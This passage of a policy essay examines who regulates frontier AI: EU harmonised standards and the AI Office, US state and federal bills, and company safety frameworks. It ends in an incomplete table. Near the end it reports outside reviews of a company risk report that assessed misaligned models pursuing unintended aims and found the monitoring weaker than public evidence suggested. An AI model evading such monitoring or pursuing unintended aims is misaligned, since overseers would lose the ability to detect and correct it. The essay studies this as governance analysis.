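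The European Commission may not accept prEN 18228, which relies on a company's own criteria for acceptable risk. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission says its checklist for AI standards includes whether a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Two inspectors could agree that a provider had followed prEN 18228 but disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, so the Commission will have to decide whether the company's own criteria are good enough.

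Human oversight presents a similar choice. The draft standard that covers it, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for comment on 28 May 2026. A committee can specify a stop button, a log of decisions and training for the staff who use them. It is harder to specify when a recruiter who approves 99% of the program's suggestions is overseeing it rather than just clicking "approve".

### Who sits on the committee, and who pays?

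Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses had representatives there, as did several non-profits, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

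EU law gives a recognised role in European standards to four organisations, which represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), small businesses (SBS) and environmental groups (ECOS). SBS chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. None of the four can vote on a standard, because only the national bodies vote.

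Most experts' employers pay for their time, which favours organisations that can spare an engineer for several years. To compensate, the EU gives the four organisations about €4.2 million a year between them, though that covers standards on every subject. A separate EU programme, StandICT, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts on digital standards, or less than €8,000 each on average. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still limit civil society's participation.

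Studies of who takes part in JTC 21 reach conflicting results. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined a sample of the committee's experts and found that only 23 (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

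Both could be right, but if academics and civil society account for about a quarter, public authorities and independents would have to supply at least another quarter. An "independent" might be a retired professor or a consultant with a large technology company as a client, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. Outsiders cannot check, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

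Participants may not reveal who else attended without those people's consent, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's working documents. The Commission gave data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding the minutes. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the rules for those groups to the committee because they would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

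That is a good argument for letting AI companies help design tests. It is a weaker argument for letting them help decide how much risk other people should bear, because they would save money if more risk were allowed. It is not an argument against publishing the experts' affiliations, since doing so would exclude nobody. On publishing affiliations, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

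The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how.

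### When a private standard is part of EU law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show why the committee's membership matters so much. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder argued that the rock did not meet the standard in the contract, which was the Irish version of a harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written.

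In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. The Court pointed to the Commission's control over the process, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. The committee that writes a standard therefore does not have final authority over what it means. If providers and inspectors disagreed about a phrase in EN 18286, a national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

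In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people should be able to read the law that applies to them. The Commission must therefore disclose cited standards on request. People can still buy them, and DIN sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80.

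The Commission interprets the second ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect until it appears in the Official Journal, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts, minutes or lists of participants. In an April 2026 letter, the Ombudsman noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes and participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). If the Commission is right, people can read a rule on acceptable risk once it applies to them but cannot find out who argued for it.

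The rulings make the Commission answerable for the standards it cites, but responsibility remains divided. The Commission accepts that it must monitor the process and review the result, while insisting that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content. If a cited standard turned out to allow too much risk, critics could blame the Commission for approving it, and the Commission could reply that the committee wrote it.

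### Standards that nobody has to follow

Most AI standards have no such link to legislation. The two main worldwide standards bodies published the best known of these, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI, and a company can pay an auditor to certify that it complies.

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, although adopting it could have saved the EU time. The Commission found that the two systems define "risk" differently and have different purposes. The AI Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a company's management system may also be meant to protect the company. If a hiring program is biased, for example, the Act covers the harm to applicants' rights, while the company's system may also cover the risk of a lawsuit.

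In the United States, the main text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in 2023. It sorts a company's tasks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like the European draft, it does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate.

Such texts can gain force without a regulator. A hospital might buy diagnostic software only from a seller with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and could sue if the seller let it lapse. In the Dublin case, too, a contract obliged the supplier to meet the standard. An insurer could charge a company more if it has no recognised risk process. In a negligence case, a judge could treat a widely used framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

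Legislators can also reward compliance. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, whose start lawmakers later postponed, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and were following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Texas has a similar provision that refers to NIST's guidance on generative AI. In each case, someone else gives authority to the text that the standards body writes. A hospital that thinks the standard is too weak can ask for more in its contract, but a person affected by a harmonised standard cannot.

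### Late standards and a postponed law

Experience with the AI Act so far does not support the claim, often made by supporters of standards, that committees can keep up with technology better than parliaments can. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025. It took about 41 months to get from the Commission's first request to the first citation, compared with about 39 months for the whole AI Act to go from proposal to publication.

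The comparison is a little unfair, because legislators were still changing the Act during the first year of drafting the standards. The early drafts also needed a lot of work. When a dozen officials reviewed them all in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and standards would go through fewer stages before publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern is understandable because a private committee is not elected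 and depends largely on broad agreement for its legitimacy.

The fast track has still been too slow. By 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was the only finished standard and the rest were in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The risk management standard is very unlikely to appear before the end of the year, because German comments on it are open until 11 November.

The EU therefore changed the law. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The regulation's recitals refer to the "delayed preparation of standards".

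The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the Commission's plan, the pace of a private committee would have helped determine when the law took effect. With fixed dates, companies must still meet their duties if the committee is late, but they cannot rely on the presumption of conformity.

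Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the changes are "more cosmetic than real". People who think the Act is about right could share part of her worry. The extra months should help JTC 21 finish its documents, but they do not make it easier to say how much risk is acceptable.

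### Does any standard cover AGI?

No harmonised standard covers AGI. The ten subjects in the Commission's request for standards concern high-risk systems. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the type closest to AGI. It points developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

Extending the existing drafts would be difficult because the method in prEN 18228 starts from a system's intended purpose. That purpose is clear enough for a program that screens job applicants, but a general model has thousands of uses, and the company may not know most of them. The vaccine model's intended purpose is to help laboratories, but the biologists are worried about a use its maker never intended.

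The definition of risk is another problem. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people, and another thinks the chance is 1 in a million. The first expects 1,000 deaths on average and the second expects one. For lifts or toys, accident records would show who was closer, but nobody has such records for AGI. There is also no "generally acknowledged state of the art" in controlling AGI for a provider to take into account.

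A committee could still standardise parts of the task, such as how to protect a model from theft, how to report an incident or how to document a test so that others can repeat it. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI goes somewhat further by listing help with biological and chemical weapons among the risks that companies should manage. But it is voluntary and sets no limit on how much help a model may give. Neither the biologists nor the company could show whether the vaccine model met a legally recognised standard.

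## What does a law settle when it names a regulator?

A legislature can create a regulator and give it the power to stop a release, which no declaration or standards committee can do. The EU has done this for the most capable AI models, and three proposals in the US Congress would do something similar. The EU law and the US proposals all name the public body in charge, but they differ on what it should do, and each leaves some decisions to companies, courts or later officials.

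### Who does what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A maker can argue that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model under it.

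If the vaccine model were in this class, five bodies would have some part in its fate:

- The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require its maker to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Formally these powers belong to the Commission, which has entrusted the work to the Office.
- National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, including the rules for high-risk products that companies build on general-purpose models. They cannot fine a maker for breaching the rules on models, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers.
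- The European AI Board has one representative from each member state. The Office must consult it before testing a model, but the Board has no veto.
- A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Office may then investigate but does not have to.
- The Court of Justice can annul the Commission's decisions, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

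This answers most of the questions that the international principles left open, though the biologists would still struggle to have their complaint heard. Only companies that build on a general-purpose model have an explicit right to complain to the Office about the model's maker. The biologists could complain to a national authority and hope that it passed the matter on, or try to interest the scientific panel. If the Office then did nothing, they probably could not sue, because EU law generally lets outsiders challenge a decision only if it affects them directly and individually. The company could go to court to challenge any order against it.

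The Act also lets a company release a model without the Office's approval. That matters less for a model that runs on the company's own computers, since the company can switch it off later. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

### How the code of practice fills in the detail

The Act describes the duties of model makers in a few paragraphs, so the AI Office organised a code of practice to explain how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting groups. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups commented on three drafts, and the model makers also met the experts separately. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

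More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply with the law. Companies that refuse have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned that it may ask them for more information.

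The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company behind the vaccine model would therefore have to assess the risk of biological attacks. But it would set its own criteria for acceptable risk and explain them to the Office, much as providers would under the draft European standard on risk management.

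The Office may disagree with the company's criteria. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model makers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU law therefore settles who may overrule the company, but neither the Act nor the code contains a number that would let the company predict when it would be overruled.

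### California and New York

The United States has no comparable federal law, and states have acted before Congress. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Partly because of the controversy over that bill, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Attorney General can seek penalties of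 up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amended law has no such ban.

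Neither state gives an official a general power to approve the vaccine model or keep it off the market. California could seek a penalty if the company released a model with abilities that its own document had ruled out, but the biologists would have little basis for a complaint under SB 53 if the document allowed the release. The law requires the document to cover certain subjects, and within those subjects the state enforces the company's own judgement about risk.

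*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says a consensus is emerging that frontier AI regulation should focus on having companies implement and publish safety frameworks. Much still has to be worked out in practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choices California makes in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

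### The attempt to override the states

Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes how the White House kept trying to limit state laws by pushing for preemption in Congress, ordering federal agencies to challenge state rules, and pressuring Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

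In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

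The draft's definitions also differed from the states', and a regulator's power depends partly on such definitions. Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk involves deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft omitted those words. If criminals used one model in ten separate attacks that killed six people each, the 60 deaths might have counted as a catastrophe under the June draft. They would not count under California's law, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

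Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate matters such as child safety and government purchasing. Trahan's office credits this change with winning over Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had criticised the earlier draft.

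Even the narrower clause was unclear about existing state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as a bar on "new substantive obligations", but lists three existing laws, in California, New York and Illinois, as examples of what the clause targeted. A court might have had to decide whether those laws survived.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. By December, however, the three main proposals on frontier AI all left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call a "remarkable shift".

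Federal officials have acted without a new statute. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). It has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But Trahan complained that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", as quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*.

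### Three proposals for one department

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

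| Proposal | Who sets the test? | Who runs it? | Who can block a model? | What happens to stronger state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard. In the July text, verifiers propose methods and a Commerce official approves them | Independent verification organisations | The Secretary of Commerce, in the July text only for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | They remain. The July text barred new duties on some subjects |
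| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | They remain |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | They remain |

Suppose nobody can tell whether the vaccine model would give a terrorist much help. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait to release it until the regulator was satisfied. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company could release it unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, so doubt alone would not delay the release.

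The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in a company's work. Government evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

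The July FRONTIER text relies more on private bodies. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, this organisation would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods to an Under Secretary of Commerce. It would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. This is close to the system of competing private regulators overseen by the government.

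The verifiers would have to apply a fairly definite test. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires enough risk mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose the vaccine model would save 5,000 lives and the feared epidemic would kill 10 million people. Counting only lives, the benefit outweighs the risk if the chance of the epidemic is below 1 in 2,000 (5,000 ÷ 10,000,000). A verifier who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would expect 1,000 deaths and pass the model, while another who put it at 1 in 1,000 would expect 10,000 deaths and fail it.

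That is more precise than "AI should be safe", and it at least lets the two verifiers see which number they disagree about. It also builds in a moral choice, because the test permits a small chance of a terrible outcome if the benefit is large enough, and some people would reject that however large the benefit. The test also doesn't specify whether benefits to the company's shareholders or to patients abroad should count.

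Passing a bill would not by itself produce a working regulator. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on an OpenAI blueprint, notes that a requirement to test models before release works only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can keep up with releases. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

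According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July FRONTIER bill created the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions and authorised no budget or special hiring powers. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write several sets of rules while also finding an office and staff. Trahan has since revised these provisions, but the July bill shows that a legislature can name a regulator without giving it the means to do its job.

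### Who interprets the regulator's powers?

Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several kinds of incident. One kind is the model giving help with a biological weapon when that help is not publicly available.

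Suppose the Secretary suspends the vaccine model because it could provide such help, although nobody knows of a terrorist seeking it. The company objects that "imminent" means an attack must be close. The Secretary answers that the risk already exists, so it is "present", which is all the definition requires. Both readings fit the words reasonably well.

Before 2024 the Secretary would have had an advantage in court. Under a doctrine from the 1984 case *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law that it administered. The US Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that judges must use "independent judgment" to decide whether an agency has stayed within its powers. They may find the agency's reading persuasive, but they cannot adopt it just because the statute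 is ambiguous.

The company could therefore ask judges to decide what "impending" means. Under the July text, such cases would go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and then to the appeals court there. Naming the Secretary would settle who could suspend the model, but a court would decide what the Secretary's power covered.

Congress can still leave some choices to an agency. Under *Loper Bright*, when a statute gives an agency discretion, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly, but they don't make the choice themselves. Parts of the July FRONTIER text give this kind of discretion. For example, the Under Secretary would update the rules for companies' safety documents as the official "determines to be necessary or appropriate". The definition of imminent catastrophic risk has no such phrase, though the sponsors could easily add one. Judges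 would probably also give weight to the Secretary's findings about what the model can do, because these are questions of fact.

The length of a court case may also favour the Secretary. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing within the administration, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A full court case could easily outlast the suspension, so the Secretary's interpretation would decide what happened to the vaccine model and the court's ruling would mainly affect later cases.

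The July text would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have used export controls for that purpose, which it might otherwise consider after its 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models.

EU courts take a broadly similar approach. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the AI Act means, but it usually gives the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments. So it might defer to the AI Office on how well the vaccine model could design a pathogen but still reject the Office's view of what counts as a systemic risk.

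### Is the gap only temporary?

Legislatures routinely decide who should regulate dangerous things. One could argue, then, that AI principles leave the choice of institution open only because lawmakers have not yet passed a statute, and that the problem disappears once they do. The EU's experience gives this view some support. The AI Act has named a judge, so the biologists and the company no longer have to argue about which judge "benefit everyone" implies.

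But the reply doesn't explain how principles could have closed the gap, only who closes it. The sponsors of the three congressional proposals agree that outsiders should check the most capable models and that the government should be able to stop a dangerous one, but they disagree about whether a company needs permission first and whether officials or private bodies should do the testing. Congress would have to choose between these designs by voting, on grounds such as cost, speed and trust in the Commerce Department.

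A statute also settles who decides only in the places it covers. The EU, California and New York have each named their own authorities, and a federal law that left state laws in place would add another. The company could comply with its published document in California and still face an order from the EU. Several authorities could therefore judge the vaccine model, and lawmakers have set no common rule for what happens when those authorities disagree.

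How long the gap lasts depends partly on politics. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July FRONTIER bill as still in committee, and any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028.

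By then the models may have changed enough to reopen the question. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency that tries to apply an old statute to them cannot count on judges to accept its reading, so Congress may have to amend the law more often. The July FRONTIER text applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with half that amount, and the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

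## Who judges whether a system is safe enough, or has reached AGI?

Many commitments about advanced AI depend on conditions that are much harder to check than whether a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which two people with the same training records can agree on. A company may promise stricter safeguards once its models become dangerous, two companies may sign a contract whose terms change once AGI exists, and campaigners may demand a ban until superintelligence is safe. Somebody has to decide whether the condition holds, and that decision can matter more than the wording of the commitment.

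### The company as judge

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic built the original policy on if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. In rough outline, a company applying this to the vaccine model would first describe a threat, such as a small group with little money or training making a known pathogen. It would then set a threshold for how much help from a model would make this threat seriously worse. Next it would test the model, usually starting with written questions about biology and moving on to longer exercises with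 experts. If the model had reached the threshold, the company would release it only after adding safeguards, such as classifiers, which are programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones.

Testing whether a system is safe enough is hard. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so Anthropic says it can no longer argue strongly that a model's risks are low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risks are high, either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

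Even a fast trial might not settle the question. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and 20 of them have the vaccine model's help. Six of those 20 succeed, compared with three of the 20 without help. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +40 percentage points. If the threshold is "significant help", the company could reasonably say that the trial found no clear effect, and the biologists could reasonably say that it failed to rule out a large one.

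Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

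Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests and interpreted the results. Under the 2025 version of its policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. OpenAI invites outside laboratories to test some models before release, as it did with GPT-5, but describes their work as a supplement to evaluations under its own framework.

A company has some advantages as a judge. Its staff know the model better than anyone else and can withhold it the same day. Anthropic also has some evidence that a framework can restrain the company that wrote it. It says that when it could not tell whether models had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, and that the need to comply pushed it to develop better classifiers. But Anthropic acknowledges that those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it is harder for a company to judge itself when the cautious answer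 would mean losing its lead.

### When the judge can rewrite the rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

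The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a roadmap of public safety goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards these goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones may reach dangerous capabilities first, and the careful one will have less influence over what they do. One executive made roughly this point when explaining the decision to TIME, according to Semafor. Anthropic could instead have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

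However, competition was an obvious possibility in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to tying itself "to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. Anthropic, however, could release itself from its pledge, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the earlier version.

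Smaller revisions have followed quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had therefore revised its threshold for novel weapons a few months before it found that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it.

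Revising a threshold doesn't necessarily weaken it. Researchers learn which tests are informative, and a rule written for chatbots in 2023 may fit agents badly. But frequent changes make verdicts hard to compare. If a company says in spring that a model is near the threshold and in autumn that a stronger one is below it, readers need to know whether the safeguards, the evidence or the rule changed. California's law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them change the frameworks if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

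### Outside reviewers check the company's reasoning

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and requires outside review in some circumstances. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has done several of these reviews.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

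Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

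METR's verdict might also hold for somewhat stronger models if good safeguards made these models safe. But if they were safe because their ability was limited, the verdict will stop holding as ability improves, which METR's own measurements show is happening fast.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, disagrees more directly with Anthropic about a threshold. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a reviewer and a company can still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed after looking at much the same evidence, and Anthropic does not have to accept the opinion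 METR publishes.

### Access, publication and redaction

A reviewer's opinion is more useful if the reviewer can see the important evidence and report it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

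Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work under the new arrangement. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, all AI research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares the terms of METR's October review with those of two of the new arrangements. The details come from Jurkovic and colleagues, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

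| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
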